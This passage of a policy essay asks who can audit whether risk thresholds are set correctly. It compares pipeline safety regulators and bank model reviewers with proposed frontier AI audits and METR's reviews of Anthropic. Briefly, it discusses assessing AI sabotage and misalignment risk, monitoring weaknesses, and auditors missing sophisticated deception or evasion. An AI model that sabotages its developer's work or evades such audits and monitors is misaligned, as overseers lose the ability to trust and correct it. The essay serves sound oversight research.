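Anyone can repeat Stephens's calculation, because the derivation is public and so are the pressures and diameters of many of the pipes that ruptured. The NTSB can also visit accident sites and demand records, and GAO has a legal right to see federal agencies' files. Without those powers, both would have depended largely on what operators and PHMSA chose to tell them.

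Neither the NTSB nor GAO answers to PHMSA. The NTSB has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975, and GAO works for Congress. The National Academies study is less clearly independent, because the Department of Transportation is responsible for the formula and is paying for the study. The nine committee members listed by the National Academies include two former PHMSA employees, one of whom retired in 2024 as a senior technical adviser. A third member sat on PHMSA's gas pipeline advisory committee until 2024, and a fourth spent 45 years at a gas company.

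These ties warrant care but probably not alarm. Few people outside the industry and its regulators know how operators apply the formula, and none of the members' biographies mentions a role in writing the 2003 rule. The committee also includes two people from the fire service, a combustion researcher, and a chair who has investigated disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion. The Academies required members to disclose conflicts of interest confidentially and invited public comments on the appointments.

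PHMSA also had to respond to the NTSB, because the 2002 law that ordered the pipeline rule requires the agency to report to Congress each year on the NTSB's recommendations and its response to each. An answer of "strongly consider" meets this requirement as well as a new formula would, and the constant is still 0.69 four years after the recommendation.

The Senate bill would similarly require PHMSA to explain publicly why it rejected advice from its own advisory committees. This requirement would not have changed the 2003 decision on the radius, because RSPA followed its committee's advice and overrode its own staff.

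### Validation inside banks

Banks routinely do something close to a validity audit. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out the practice in 2011 in joint guidance known as SR 11-7. Under the guidance, people who neither built nor used a model, and had no stake in the result, were to examine its theory and data, monitor its performance, and compare its forecasts with what happened. They were to review each model at least once a year. If they found serious faults, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the faults were fixed. Internal auditors were separately to check that everyone had followed the bank's policy on models.

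The reviewers can be employees of the same bank, so the guidance emphasized their incentives, competence and influence. Weaknesses in these areas let a flawed model through at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. A trading unit that had exceeded its value-at-risk limit wanted a new model, which cut its reported risk roughly in half, and the bank's reviewers approved it. In a 2013 report, the bank described a spreadsheet that divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average, which halved the result. The bank also found evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the unit, which went on to lose about $6 billion.

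A bank's reviewers check its models but not the regulator's rules. They can reject a faulty forecast of trading losses, but they have no say over the Basel Committee's multiplier of three. In AI, the equivalent reviewer could tell a developer that its biology test was poor but could not change the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Four levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine whole AI companies using confidential information and state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The paper defines four levels of assurance. Its cost figures are loose estimates.

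| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months or more | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
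| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. A level 2 audit would cost about 1% of the $100 million training run that California's vetoed SB 1047 was written to cover, so cost is a weak reason for a leading developer to refuse one.

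A higher level makes the auditor more certain of the answer but does not change the question the audit addresses. One example of a level 3 finding from Brundage and colleagues is that a company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above "the agreed threshold". An auditor could establish this beyond reasonable doubt even if the threshold were ten times too high.

Most of the proposed work is compliance auditing. Auditors would verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. But they would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, so they could reject a test that every new model passes. That would be a real step towards validating capability thresholds.

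Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor's correct conclusions about one model may not hold for the whole company, because a developer may have a well-guarded public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. Audit conclusions also go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Lawmakers could attach a similar expiry condition to a compute threshold.

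### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon estimates, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with varying access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. It saw passages withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

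In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals nobody intended. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

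Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

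If the risk is low because the model's ability is limited, the finding provides little reassurance about the next model. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That criticism concerns missed cases and comes close to a validity audit.

METR published two more documents on 5 November, after a separate investigation with much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further and said that, on her reading of the evidence and the policy, Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days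 after METR's reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

Wider access seems to have changed the estimate. By Zvi's account, including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up in AI progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9, much closer to the threshold of 2. But whether a company has crossed its own threshold is a question of compliance. Even an entirely correct answer from METR would not show whether a doubling in the pace of progress was the right threshold.

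Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and much the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right that six people cannot check everything the company does, but auditing the validity of a single threshold is a smaller job. The National Academies have given the pipeline formula to a committee of nine.

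### Audit duties in law

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel advises on which models pose systemic risk and helps develop ways to test them. It can also send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk or meeting the conditions for systemic risk. An alert could identify a dangerous model below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission decides whether to act. The panel can also advise that the threshold is wrong but cannot change it.

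California has moved away from compulsory audits. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. SB 53 requires them to publish how they approach the use of outside assessors and, when they release a frontier model, how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's governor said that the amended RAISE Act would create an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The regulator already supervises banks, so the office would have colleagues who know how to examine a company's models.

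At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House accord the companies signed in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's pledge as a partnership with outside "auditors or evaluators", so the company's arrangement with METR may already satisfy it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

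### Who can say that a threshold is wrong?

Anyone can publish an opinion about a threshold. It carries more weight if giving it is somebody's job and somebody else has to respond.

| Who | What they examine | What follows if they find a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NTSB | The pipeline formula, after an accident | PHMSA reports its response to Congress |
| GAO | Whether PHMSA has the data to judge the formula | GAO tracks whether PHMSA acts |
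| National Academies committee | The pipeline formula | PHMSA receives recommendations |
| Bank model reviewers | The bank's own models | The bank restricts or drops the model |
| EU scientific panel | AI models and their classification | The Commission may investigate or designate a model |
| METR at Anthropic | The company's claims about risk | The company decides what to do |

Of these, only the bank's reviewers can stop anyone from using a number, and only inside their own bank. A court can strike down an agency's formula, but it considers only whether the formula has some rational basis.

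A good reason not to let auditors change legal thresholds is that engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. The NTSB's role respects this division, because it can declare the assumptions unrealistic while PHMSA remains responsible for the rule. No equivalent body has the right to an official answer when it criticizes the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In California, a department of the state government conducts a yearly review, and lawmakers are free to ignore its advice.

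Auditing a company's own thresholds is also difficult because the company can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report to its AI-research threshold, its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and its procedures for redaction and review. Each change may be an improvement, but an auditor who checks only compliance has to accept the current version and has no standing to object that the older one was better.

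### Payment, secrecy and standards

Critics of private auditing often point out that auditors want to please whoever pays them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, provides good evidence for this. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

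The objection is sound, but there is a remedy. Brundage and colleagues would apply part of it at level 3, where funding must come from someone other than the audited company. For now they recommend levels 1 and 2, which rely on disclosure. Level 2 adds measures such as waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. Measurements would also be harder to repeat in AI. Anyone with the right instrument can retest a chimney, but two experts may examine the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

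An auditor can depend on a company for access as well as money. METR said in 2025 that it had not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they had given it free access and computing credits. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building, whereas the NTSB can investigate a pipeline rupture without the operator's permission.

Secrecy is a harder problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give competitors a roadmap and make the risk worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

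McCandlish's argument is reasonable, since rapid progress is the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't judge whether METR chose the right one. Competent investigators also make mistakes. The NTSB's wrong radius for Sissonville was discovered because the figures were public, and a similar error in the redacted evidence could go unnoticed for years.

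METR reduced the problem somewhat by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees auditors of public companies. A second team with access to the same evidence could catch errors without revealing anything to competitors, though it would need the company's consent or a law compelling access.

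The remaining objection is that auditors have no agreed standard for AI comparable to the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use. GAO had no standard for pipeline formulas either, but it showed that a yes-or-no form was inadequate by applying the general federal principle that agencies should obtain relevant data from reliable sources. An auditor could apply the same principle to a regulator that collects incident reports only about models above its threshold.

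An auditor can use general principles to find missing evidence, but not to settle a close case such as Anthropic's estimated speed-up of 1.88 against a threshold of 2. The auditor could confirm every figure and still not know whether the model had passed, because the policy has no rule for handling uncertainty in the estimate.

The six companies that promised to hire auditors by 31 December will have to choose them before the accord's minimum standards are due on 31 January 2027. Reuters describes these as standards for internal controls, so auditors who apply them will mainly check how companies manage risk, not whether their thresholds are set at the right level.
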